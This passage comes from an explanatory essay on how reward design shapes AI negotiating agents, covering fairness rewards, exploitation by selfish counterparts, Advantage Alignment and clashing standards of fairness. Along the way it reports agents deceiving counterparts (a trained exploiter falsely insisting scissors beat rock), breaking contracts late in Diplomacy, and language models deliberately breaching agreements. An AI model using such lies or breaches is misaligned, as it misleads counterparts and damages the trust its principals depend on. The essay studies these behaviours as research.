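With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of the possible deals, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. Both sides lost out when deals failed, but the trained buyer still earned a higher reward than any other buyer, so by that measure this tougher buyer was the better advocate for its side.

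These experiments involved only price. The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* bargained over seven to ten contract terms, so they could also create value. The two largest models took most of their gains from the buyers at the lower learning rate and about half at triple that rate. The table gives the changes in payoff compared with the same model before training. Payoffs range from 0, a side's worst possible contract, to 1, its best.

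| Seller's size (parameters) | Learning rate | Seller | Buyer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | Lower | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | Lower | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | Lower | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5 billion | Tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

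The combined payoff didn't fall for any of these sellers, at least in the negotiations that both the trained and untrained versions completed. For the 12- and 31-billion-parameter sellers, the small increases in combined payoff at the lower rate could easily be due to chance. At either rate, between 75% and 81% of these two models' own gains came from terms such as price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They may have made these gains by opening with fuller demands. Before training, the largest model named any terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, it almost always named some, and its first message covered about 70% of the contract.

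The two 31-billion-parameter sellers gained almost the same amount for their own side, but one reduced its buyers' payoffs by nearly twice as much as the other. A reward based only on the seller's own payoff would score them almost equally. Adding a tenth of the buyer's payoff to the reward would give a higher score to the seller that did less harm, and the principal would never give up more than a tenth of a point for each point the buyer gained. With the same weight, A's agent in the four-deal example would still choose deal 1, which scores 22.1 against 20.4 for deal 2. An agent trained with this reward would avoid pointless harm to its counterpart and still bargain for its own side.

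Even a reward meant to serve one side can fail to do so. Bergemann and colleagues trained models partly on their share of the surplus, but scored that share as zero both when an agent walked away and when it accepted a losing deal, although a loss is worse for the principal than no sale. They first had an 8-billion-parameter model imitate good negotiations, then applied reinforcement learning. When no profitable deal existed and the buyer was OpenAI's o3-mini, the model sold anyway in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues penalized offers above the budget, and their trained buyer made such an offer in only 0.1% of negotiations.

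### Why a principal might choose a fair agent

Even a self-interested principal may not want the toughest possible advocate. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin made this argument about lawyers in 1994. Two sides in a lawsuit can both save money by cooperating, for instance by sharing documents willingly, but each is tempted to hold back while the other is open. Clients who will never meet again have little reason to believe each other's promises to cooperate. Lawyers take part in many cases, so a lawyer known for cooperating has a reputation to lose. Hiring such a lawyer makes a client's promise more believable.

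An AI agent could play the same role if counterparts knew how it behaved. One model might take part in millions of negotiations, so it could build a reputation faster than a lawyer could. Suppose A takes deal 1 when it could have had deal 3, and B refuses to deal with A again. A gains 8 points now but loses the 14 it could have had next time. A therefore does better by taking deal 3 if the chance of another negotiation is above 4 in 7.

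But this is an argument for counting the whole relationship in A's payoff, and it doesn't require A's agent to value B's points for their own sake. An own-payoff agent trained over many rounds with the same counterparts could in principle learn restraint, just as a selfish A learns to offer deal 3 to people who refuse anything worse. In practice, when own-payoff agents play each other repeatedly, both often end up greedy, as the next section explains. A reward that includes some concern for fairness may therefore serve the principal better than one equal to the principal's payoff. Against people, for example, Chawla and colleagues' fair agents earned at least as much for themselves as the selfish ones did.

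A principal can also ask for fairness. Before Project Deal, one employee told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the other traders were coworkers. Another wanted it to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. An agent that went easy on the first employee's coworkers would be loyally doing what its principal wanted, even if it didn't get the best price. Anthropic's account of helpfulness allows for this, because Claude should consider a person's deeper goals as well as the literal request. Supporters of one-sided agents can fairly object, though, to a developer who chooses fairness on people's behalf without telling them.

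Instructing an agent to be fair may not be enough, though. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. If instructions to be fair have as little effect, a principal who wants a fair agent will need a model trained to be fair. People would also need to know what they were agreeing to, since an option labelled "fair" could leave A anywhere from 2 to 12 points worse off.

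A might agree to deal 3 only if B's agent follows the same standard. Once both principals accept this, they have something close to a mediator, who works for both sides with their knowledge. The joint surplus, the Nash product and the egalitarian standard are all natural rewards for an AI mediator. Neither side expects it to be an advocate, and each can decide how much to tell it. The loyalty objection is strongest when an agent claims to represent A but behaves like a mediator.

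The two roles are harder to keep apart when one company's model represents both sides, as Claude did throughout Project Deal. Even if the developer trains its agents only to be loyal, that training shapes how both sides bargain and therefore how the gains are likely to be divided. The o3 sellers came out well ahead of their o3 buyers, although presumably no one at OpenAI chose that split.

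## Whether selfish counterparts exploit these agents

Suppose two sides have 100 points to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent that maximises the joint surplus earns a reward of 100 from any division and 0 from a failed negotiation, so it accepts 1 point as readily as 50. It will even accept a loss if the counterpart gains more, as in the fifth deal described earlier. A counterpart that knows this, or learns it by trial and error, can ask for all 100 points.

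An own-payoff agent also accepts 1 point if the only alternative is nothing, but it behaves differently when there is still time to bargain. Suppose that if an agent refuses 1 point, the counterpart will agree to an even split with probability p and otherwise walk away. An own-payoff agent compares 1 with 50p and refuses if p is above 2%. A joint-surplus agent compares 100 with 100p, so it won't take even a tiny risk of losing the deal to improve its principal's share.

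The table gives the chance of an even split that each agent needs before it turns down an offer.

| Reward | Offer of 1 | Offer of 20 | Offer of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Own payoff plus a tenth of the counterpart's | 20% | 51% | 84% |
| Nash product | 4% | 64% | 96% |
| Joint surplus | Never refuses | Never refuses | Never refuses |
| Own payoff with an envy weight of 0.75 | Always refuses | Always refuses | 50% |

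Envy gives the best protection. With an envy weight of 0.75, the agent prefers no deal to any share below 30 of the 100 points, because at 30 the penalty for the 40-point gap cancels the gain. With the average human weight of 0.467, the minimum is about 24. A selfish counterpart can still hold the agent to its minimum, and can lower that minimum by hiding its own gains. If the split is 20–80 but the agent believes the counterpart is getting only 20, the deal looks fair to the agent. An agent with a guilt weight above 0.5 can also be exploited, because it gives points away to a counterpart that seems to be behind.

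The Nash product rules out deals in which only the principal loses, but accepting 1 point still scores higher than no deal, because 1 × 99 is more than 0. An agent trained on it is also more willing than an own-payoff agent to accept every offer in the table. It proposes even splits when it makes the offers, but a counterpart that insists on 60–40 will usually get it. Even a weight of one tenth on the counterpart's payoff, as in the previous section, makes an agent noticeably more willing to accept a very bad offer.

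Honesty also makes these agents easier to exploit. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of contracts between language models, gives the example of someone who would trade ten oranges for one apple but pretends to like apples less in order to give up only five. The joint-surplus agents that Liao and colleagues trained often stated their exact values. In the fruit example, doing so would let a selfish counterpart ask for all ten oranges.

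### Early experiments

In 2018, Cao and colleagues tested for exploitation with their fruit-dividing agents. They trained one agent against a community of ten. Either one or five members of the community received the joint-surplus reward, and the rest were selfish. In each training episode, the agent played a batch of games with a random member, and both learned from the results. In some runs, the agent could also see a name-tag identifying the member. The researchers measured how well the agent did against the joint-surplus members.

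The table shows what a selfish agent earned, as a share of what the whole pool was worth to it. In these games the agents could see each other's proposals but couldn't send other messages.

| Joint-surplus members out of ten | Moving first, no name-tags | Moving first, name-tags | Moving second, no name-tags | Moving second, name-tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

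When two selfish agents bargained with visible proposals, each got a little more than half of the pool's value. With name-tags and five joint-surplus members to practise on, a selfish agent took practically everything it valued. Recognising partners is usually a defence against cheats, but here it helped the selfish agent, presumably by letting it make full demands of the members that would give in and haggle with the others. Nobody told it which members were which, but it learned to group them by reward from the way they bargained.

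The joint-surplus members also did badly by their own measure, because when one side takes the whole pool, the pair gets on average only about 73% of the best possible total. The members would have scored higher by keeping the items they valued more than the other side did, but once the other side had demanded everything, refusing could have reduced the total to zero.

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) had small neural networks negotiate over which of six clauses to put in a contract. Each clause helped or hurt each side by an amount only that side knew. The agents exchanged up to 30 offers, and both lost half a point if they reached no agreement. Selfish agents were rewarded with their own points. "Prosocial" agents were too, but only if the deal was efficient and left both sides with a positive score. Any other deal lost them half a point. The prosocial reward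 depends on more than the agent's own score, but it differs from the joint-surplus reward because the agent gets nothing extra when the counterpart does better.

Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in every pairing. The highest possible score is 1.

| Prosocial agent trained with | Selfish agent trained with | Prosocial agent's score | Selfish agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial partner | Selfish partner | 0.44 | 0.75 |
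| Prosocial partner | Prosocial partner | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Selfish partner | Selfish partner | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Selfish partner | Prosocial partner | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The agents in the last row had trained with each other. The prosocial agent that had trained with a selfish agent lost by less, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from never having trained with one.

However, an agent that is outscored by a stubborn counterpart can still do better by giving way than by reaching a deadlock. When the two kinds of selfish agent met for the first time, they agreed in only 59% of negotiations and scored 0.42 and 0.48. Against either of them, the prosocial agent that had trained with a selfish partner scored higher than the other selfish agent did.

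Sunder and colleagues also had 38 of their coworkers play against the agents, and rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent. The two prosocial agents scored 0.58 and 0.57, and the people playing them scored 0.62 and 0.57. The two selfish agents scored 0.58 and 0.61, while the people playing them scored 0.44 and 0.39. So people with a reason to win took only a little advantage of the prosocial agents, and the selfish agents' behavior lowered people's scores far more than it raised their own. The selfish agents also failed to reach a deal in more than a quarter of their games.

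### A joint-surplus reward in language models

Piche and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models, using Trust-and-Split, the coin game from the discussion of repeated dealings. In each of ten rounds, two players have ten coins to divide. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other. At first each player sees only its own hand. Each sends a message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round.

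The researchers trained Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, eight times with each method. The table shows average points per round. The third method, Advantage Alignment, is discussed below.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus with joint surplus | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint surplus with own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own payoff with own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
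| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with joint surplus | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Most of these numbers follow from the rules. Two players that always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Two players that leave all the coins to whichever of them has the winning hand get 100 and 0, for an average of 50. The joint-surplus agents came very close to 50 when they played each other.

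An agent that maximized the total against a greedy player would claim all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand. It would average 25 points and the greedy player 52.5, for a total of 77.5. If it claimed everything in every round, it would average 27.5, but the total would fall to 55. Retaliating in this way therefore lowers a joint-surplus agent's reward unless it changes how the other player behaves later. The trained agents earned even less than 25, so they must often have claimed too few coins when they held the winning hand. They had trained only with other joint-surplus agents, so they may have responded poorly to greedy play.

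The greedy agents gained almost nothing by exploiting joint-surplus agents, earning 50.6 points against them, compared with the 49.9 that joint-surplus agents earned with each other. Their victims lost more than 32 points. The extra coins that the greedy agents took were mostly worth 1 point to them and 10 to the other player. In a negotiation over price alone, the exploiter would gain every dollar the victim lost, so the incentive to exploit would be much stronger.

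But even this small gain matters when principals choose their agents. If the other side has a joint-surplus agent, a principal gets 50.6 with a selfish agent and 49.9 with a joint-surplus one. If the other side has a selfish agent, the figures are 27.5 and 17.5. The choice is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each principal does better with a selfish agent whatever the other chooses, but both do far better with two joint-surplus agents than with two selfish ones.

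Training models on their own payoffs reliably led to the worse outcome. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way in three games, and the models always ended up greedy, including some that had started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' remedy keeps the own-payoff reward but changes how the agent learns from it. The method uses each player's "advantage" in a round, which measures how much better the game went for that player from that round onwards than in other games with the same hands. Ordinary training makes a move more probable if the agent's own advantage, A_t, was positive and less probable if it was negative. Advantage Alignment replaces A_t with

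A_t + cγ(γA_(t−1) + γ²A_(t−2) + …)B_t,

where B_t is the counterpart's advantage in the same round, γ is slightly below 1 and gives less weight to older rounds, and c sets the strength of the added term.

The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent. Training favours moves that help the counterpart if those rounds went well (a positive sum) and moves that hurt it if they went badly (a negative sum). Over many games, the agent learns to return good treatment and punish greed.

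Suppose that, in a game with one earlier round and the Trust-and-Split settings of c = 2 and γ = 0.96, the agent leaves the coins to the counterpart. This gives the agent an advantage of −1 and the counterpart +1. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was +1, the credit for this move is −1 + 1.84 = 0.84, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. If the earlier advantage was −1, the credit is −1 − 1.84 = −2.84, so the agent becomes much less likely to be generous after bad treatment.

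The formula comes from research on "opponent shaping", which trains an agent to account for how its moves influence what a learning opponent does next. Training requires both sides' payoffs, as it does for a joint-surplus reward, but the finished agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 points when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 27.5 for pairs of selfish agents. Selfish agents earned only 30.0 against Advantage Alignment agents. In one game, an Advantage Alignment agent made large claims after its opponent had been greedy. Two rounds later, the opponent had started to cooperate again, and the agent did too.

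If the counterpart uses Advantage Alignment, a principal gets 41.6 by using it too and 30.0 with a selfish agent. If the counterpart is selfish, the principal gets 26.2 with Advantage Alignment, only 1.3 points less than the 27.5 from a selfish agent. In a population with just these two kinds of agent, Advantage Alignment is therefore the better choice unless more than about 90% of counterparts are selfish.

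A fixed set of selfish opponents is a fairly easy test, because none of them has learned to exploit the agent being tested. Piche and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained new ones to earn as much as possible against them. The new agents ended up cooperating, since no other strategy earned them more. The researchers also ran this procedure against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, which they set to think only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it. One of its tricks was to insist that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, which the larger model accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, also produced an exploiter. Newer models that reason for longer may not fall for such a crude lie, but the experiment shows that a capable model isn't necessarily hard to exploit.

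The method is not yet reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 combines runs that nearly succeeded with runs that failed. When the researchers tried Olmo3, a model from another family, without adjusting the settings for it, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The game also favors retaliation, because it has only two players, they meet ten times, and they learn of every lie after each round.

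Advantage Alignment also doesn't make an agent fair. An agent trained with it earned 44.9 points against joint-surplus agents, which earned 37.1, so it took some advantage of partners that never retaliate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which also studies these methods, warns that the same techniques can let one side manipulate a counterpart's learning for its own benefit.

### Not knowing who is a friend

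Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, explains that training an agent only with cooperative partners is risky because nobody knows how it will respond when a partner defects. Baker addressed this by making the reward unpredictable.

At the start of each training game, Baker's program draws random weights that set how much each agent shares in the others' rewards, from not at all to a great deal. Each agent sees only a noisy reading of these weights, along with a measure of the noise, and its partner may know more or less than it does. An agent that can't tell whether its partner cares about its reward has to watch what the partner does. In the final test, the program removes the sharing, so each agent plays only for its own reward.

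Baker trained agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average. Agents trained selfishly learned to always defect. Agents trained with random preferences learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity never appeared when agents shared rewards about equally with their teammates and knew exactly who those teammates were. Under a fixed joint-surplus reward, an agent's partner is also always a known teammate, so that reward probably won't teach reciprocity either.

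He also found that agents needed to practise against their own earlier versions, which gave them more varied opponents. Piche and colleagues found the same in one of their three games, where agents that trained only against the latest version of themselves became greedy, but leaving out the older versions made little difference in Trust-and-Split.

Some of Baker's agents could judge a player they had never faced. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the one left out watched. Baker replaced one with a program that always cooperated or always defected, and kept the agent he was testing out of play until the last round. Agents trained with uncertain preferences usually treated the program as it had treated others. In a longer test of their memory for reputations, the agents cooperated more with a partner that had earned their trust than with a defector, by up to 60% in some training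 runs, but still made many mistakes. Baker doesn't consider the method a complete solution, and he tested it only with small groups. He also notes that agents that copy each other's last move can get stuck in endless retaliation after a single error.

### Breaking promises in Diplomacy

An agent can also lose by keeping an agreement that its counterpart breaks. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and make deals about their next moves. The agents used contracts that specified what each side's units would do on the next turn.

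To choose a contract, an agent samples possible moves for itself and a partner, simulates the next turn under each combination, and uses a trained network to estimate each side's chance of winning. It estimates each side's chance without a deal in the same way, and raises this fallback if that side could get a better deal from someone else. The agent then proposes the contract with the highest Nash product of gains over these fallbacks. The agents could calculate each other's payoffs from the board, so they had no private values to lie about. When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated this way won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate.

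Kramár and colleagues tested non-binding contracts with agents that signed, assumed their partners would comply, and then made whatever move looked best. These agents won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators. The honest agents had used the Nash product to reach balanced contracts, but this did not protect them after signing.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to make any more deals with a player that had broken a contract, which greatly reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Others also attacked the cheat, choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When these agents were in the majority, they won more often than the cheats.

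The researchers then tuned a cheating agent to choose when to break its contracts against six of these retaliating agents. It kept 99.8% of its contracts in one version of the game and 99.7% in the other, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than its opponents. It cheated late, on average around turn 82 of 101 in the first version and turn 93 of 110 in the second, when its opponents had little strength left to punish it.

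The threat of retaliation deterred cheating for most of the game, but not at the end. Retaliation also hurts the agent that carries it out, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of learning agents might gradually stop retaliating. Diplomacy has only one winner, which makes betrayal more attractive than in most business dealings, but the threat of retaliation also weakens near the end of any relationship with a foreseeable end.

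### A single deal with a stranger

A one-off sale has no later round in which the buyer can punish the seller, and if neither knows anything about the other's past, they have nothing to reciprocate. The defences described so far all depend on the agents meeting again or on recognising a partner by its record.

Records of counterparts' behavior may become easier to keep. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gave language models in repeated negotiations explicit trust scores for each participant, and the models identified a hidden adversary within a few games, though they didn't use that knowledge as well as they could have. A developer could also publish how its model behaves, but Cao and colleagues' name-tags illustrate the danger that a model known to give in would attract exploiters.

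Selfish counterparts are also likely to be common. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent language models on four games in which each player gains by defecting, and every model defected when the game was played only once. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language models acting as customers often broke contracts with cooperative suppliers, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning classified about 94% of these breaches as deliberate. When their own counterparts defected, the models responded in kind in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. Models like these could easily exploit an agent trained to cooperate unconditionally.

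Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to sustain cooperation among such models. Repeated play worked much less well when partners changed between rounds. Contracts and mediators worked best. A contract binds players to payments that depend on their actions, and a mediator acts for players who delegate to it. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. If they sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, so even a selfish player should cooperate. A mediator can achieve the same result by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it and defecting if only one does.

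Binding contracts and mediators can work in a single encounter, but they solve only part of the bargaining problem. A binding contract stops a counterpart from breaking a deal, but the counterpart can still propose a terrible one, and a joint-surplus agent would sign a contract that gives its principal 1 point out of 100. A mediator can protect the principal from this if both sides agree beforehand to its rule for dividing the gains, but a selfish counterpart that expects to get 99 points has no reason to agree to such a rule.

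Competition between buyers doesn't necessarily protect a joint-surplus agent either. Suppose the agent is selling a bicycle. One buyer values it at $61 and offers $60, and another values it at $90 and offers $5. The total gain is larger with the second buyer, so the agent sells for $5. An own-payoff agent would take the $60, or use that offer to get more from the second buyer.

The most basic protection in a one-off deal is a limit that the agent can't cross, whatever its reward. A floor at the principal's fallback only prevents losses. A higher floor protects more if the counterpart believes in it, but the agent will also miss deals when the surplus is smaller than its principal thought. The next section considers a softer version, in which the agent refuses unfair offers with a set probability. A separate section covers the related problem of threats.

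The case against a plain joint-surplus reward is therefore strong for a single deal with an unknown counterpart, and it rests on arithmetic as much as on experiments. The evidence on fairness rewards is less clear. Chawla and colleagues' fair agents held their own against people, but each person played only once, so had no chance to learn the agent's weaknesses.

A better test would be to train agents on each of the rewards in the table at the start of this section, with and without a floor, using the same model and the same game. The game would need private values, several issues and the option to walk away, which Trust-and-Split lacks. The researchers would then freeze each agent and train new selfish agents to exploit it, first in single deals between strangers and then in repeated deals with known partners. They would compare the principal's own payoff with what an own-payoff agent earned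 against exploiters trained in the same way. If a fair agent with a floor matched the own-payoff agent in single deals, selfish strangers would pose little risk to its principal. If it did so only in repeated deals, developers should keep such agents for partners they expect to meet again.

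## Which standard of fairness to train on

The designers of the fair agents described so far had all decided beforehand what "fair" meant. That decision hardly matters when two sides bargain only over price in a shared currency, since most rules favour an even split. When a deal covers several things, the rules can favour different deals, and an agent trained on one rule may refuse a deal that is fair under another agent's rule.

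### Four rules and what each gives up

Most of the debate concerns four rules. The economist John Harsanyi defended maximising the sum of payoffs in 1955, arguing that someone with an equal chance of ending up on either side would want the highest average payoff, which is also the highest sum. The Nash product follows from Nash's four axioms. Ehud Kalai's egalitarian rule of 1977 maximises the smaller gain, on the principle that both sides should gain equally. The rule Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 takes the most each side could gain without pushing the other below its fallback, and favours the efficient deal that comes closest to giving both sides the same share of their respective maximums.

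In the four-deal example, the most A can gain is 22 and the most B can gain is 10. Bold marks each rule's choice.

| | Payoffs (A, B) | Sum | Nash product | Smaller gain | Share of best gain (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 22, 1 | 23 | 22 | 1 | 100%, 10% |
| Deal 2 | 20, 4 | **24** | 80 | 4 | 91%, 40% |
| Deal 3 | 14, 8 | 22 | **112** | 8 | **64%, 80%** |
| Deal 4 | 10, 10 | 20 | 100 | **10** | 45%, 100% |

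The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule select the same deal here partly because there are so few deals. If the two sides could use a lottery, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give deal 3 a 76% chance and deal 2 a 24% chance, so that each side got about 70% of its best gain. The Nash product would still favour deal 3.

All four rules are efficient and treat the two sides alike, but each lacks some other attractive property. Under the Nash product, a side can end up worse off because one of its options improved. Suppose deal 2 becomes worth 6 to B instead of 4. Deal 2's Nash product rises to 120, which beats deal 3, so B ends up with 6 points instead of 8. Kalai and Smorodinsky designed their rule to prevent this, and it still selects deal 3 after the change.

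In exchange, they gave up Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the two sides could also choose a deal worth 40 to A and nothing to B. A's best gain is now 40, so its share falls to 50% at deal 2 and 35% at deal 3. Deal 2 is now the closest to equal shares, and B's payoff drops from 8 to 4 because of a deal B has no reason to accept. A might argue that a side with more to gain should get more, and the axioms alone can't settle whether that's right.

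The sum and the egalitarian rule both depend on how the designer scales the payoffs, as the example with B's payoffs tripled showed. But under the egalitarian rule, better options never leave either side worse off if the two sides can divide gains exactly evenly. Under the sum, a better option for one side can hurt the other. If deal 1 became worth 24 to A, its total would be 25, and B would get 1 point instead of 4.

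### What the formula leaves open

After choosing a rule, a designer still has to choose a payoff scale, and that choice can involve a moral judgement. Tripling B's payoffs could be an arbitrary change of units, or it could reflect a judgement that a dollar matters three times as much to B because B is poor. Neither the Nash product nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a different outcome when B's payoffs are tripled, so a designer who wants B's need to affect the outcome would have to account for it some other way.

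The fallback can also change which deal is chosen, except when the objective is the sum. Suppose B would lose 4 points if there were no deal. Its gains from the four deals are then 5, 8, 12 and 14, and the egalitarian rule switches from deal 4 to deal 3. B gets 8 points instead of 10 because it would be worse off without a deal. That may reflect bargaining power realistically, but it seems odd to call it fair, and a designer could reasonably measure gains from some decent minimum instead.

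None of the four rules takes into account what either side did before the bargaining began. Suppose A had already spent the equivalent of 8 points developing the product. Economists usually leave this out, since the money is gone whether or not there is a deal. If the designer subtracts it from A's payoffs anyway, they become 14, 12, 6 and 2, and the egalitarian rule again selects deal 3 instead of deal 4. An agent dividing the profits of a joint project would need some way to decide how to treat earlier contributions.

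At work, the agent may also have to rely on what the principals say each deal is worth to them, and every rule rewards some kind of lie:

| Rule | False claim | Choice of deal | Liar's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B multiplies all its values by ten | 2 → 4 | 4 → 10 |
| Egalitarian | A divides all its values by five | 4 → 2 | 10 → 20 |
| Nash product | B values deal 3 at 6 instead of 8 | 3 → 4 | 8 → 10 |
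| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A values deal 1 at 40 instead of 22 | 3 → 2 | 14 → 20 |

The sum rewards a side for exaggerating its gains, and the egalitarian rule rewards it for pretending to gain very little. Rescaling all of a side's reported values doesn't change the outcome under the other two standards, but a side can still benefit from lying about the value of a single deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) notes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies here too, so a cleverer formula won't remove the problem entirely.

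### Agents trained on different standards

Two companies could each choose a reasonable standard and still build agents that can't make a deal with each other. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They describe each standard as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes.

The simplest example from Stastny and colleagues is a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless their choices match. In the symmetric version, the players get 3 and 2 respectively if both choose Bach, and 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky. If both can see the same coin toss, they can let it decide and average 2.5 each. Every standard that treats the players alike leads to this solution.

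In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the players get 4 and 1 if they both choose Bach, and 2 each if they both choose Stravinsky. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, so it is the egalitarian choice. Tossing a coin between them gives the highest Nash product, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer alone. All three ways to play are defensible, but not every demand is. If the choice were between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favour the second outcome, which has a lower total, a wider gap and a lower payoff for the worse-off player.

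Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four repeated games. The prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, the asymmetric composer game and a second coin game, are bargaining problems. In the second coin game, the players earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one player more. The player who gains less can even things out by sometimes taking a coin alone.

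They trained agents with LOLA, an early form of opponent shaping that doesn't use an explicit standard, and with a version of tit-for-tat. In the tit-for-tat version, each agent learned to cooperate in the way that its standard scored highest. It also learned a punishment strategy that gave the other player as little as possible, and switched to it when it detected cheating. The standard was either the sum of the players' payoffs or that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

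The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the first two games, these pairs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse. In the composer game, one agent could keep choosing Bach while the other kept choosing Stravinsky, so neither earned anything. In the coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes wrongly treated a partner's attempt to even out the gains as cheating and punished it.

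The LOLA agents had a similar problem in the composer game, even though they weren't given a standard. Different training runs settled on different composers, and agents could coordinate only with partners that had settled on the same one. So a developer who never thinks about fairness can still end up with an agent that follows one standard and clashes with agents that follow another.

Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents by whichever standard in use made its result look best, so the poor scores reflect real waste and not the choice of standard. But they discarded training runs in which agents rewarded for the sum of payoffs learned the egalitarian outcome in the composer game. If training often leads agents with different standards to the same outcome, agents from different companies may clash less than these results suggest.

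Their remedy is a "norm-adaptive" agent, which accepts several standards of fairness. It starts with one, and if its counterpart seems to be following a different standard, it picks another at random from its list. It checks for this before it punishes, so it doesn't treat an honest disagreement about fairness as cheating. In the composer game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common, and otherwise came close to efficient results. In both bargaining games, results improved considerably even if only one of the two agents was adaptive.

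But an agent that accepts either standard always follows the standard of a partner that accepts only one. The principals therefore have a reason to shorten their agents' lists of acceptable standards. The table shows this for the composer game, where the first player prefers the sum and the second prefers the egalitarian rule.

| | Second accepts both standards | Second accepts only the egalitarian rule |
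|---|---|---|
| **First accepts both standards** | 4, 1 or 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **First accepts only the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The principals are now playing much the same game as their agents were. Each wants to be the stubborn one, but if both are stubborn, both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues also show that better design can't remove this trade-off. Suppose A's agent aims for deal 2, B's agent aims for deal 4, and neither can be exploited. A gets 10 points at deal 4, and any strategy that earned A more than that against B's agent would be exploiting it, so A can't get more than 10. For the same reason, B can't get more than 4 from A's agent. When the two agents meet, they can therefore get at most 10 for A and 4 for B, although deal 2 and deal 4 would each be better for one side and no worse for the other. An agent that reliably did better than this would be open to exploitation. Agents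 that punish every departure from their own standard could do far worse.

The tit-for-tat agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs even after training, which made it unusually easy to tell an honest disagreement about fairness from greed. In an ordinary negotiation, a selfish agent can claim to follow whichever standard favors it, and its counterpart may have no way to check.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

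In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. The rule is meant to let you cooperate with people whose standards of fairness differ from yours without rewarding them for the difference.

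Suppose you think 12 points each is fair, your counterpart sincerely thinks the fair split is 11 for you and 13 for itself, and you each get 8 if you don't cooperate. If you accept its split, you give everyone a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for your counterpart. It would get 12 by agreeing with you, so it gains nothing by disagreeing, and you both do better than 8. Your counterpart can also safely accept, because you get less than the 11 it thinks you deserve.

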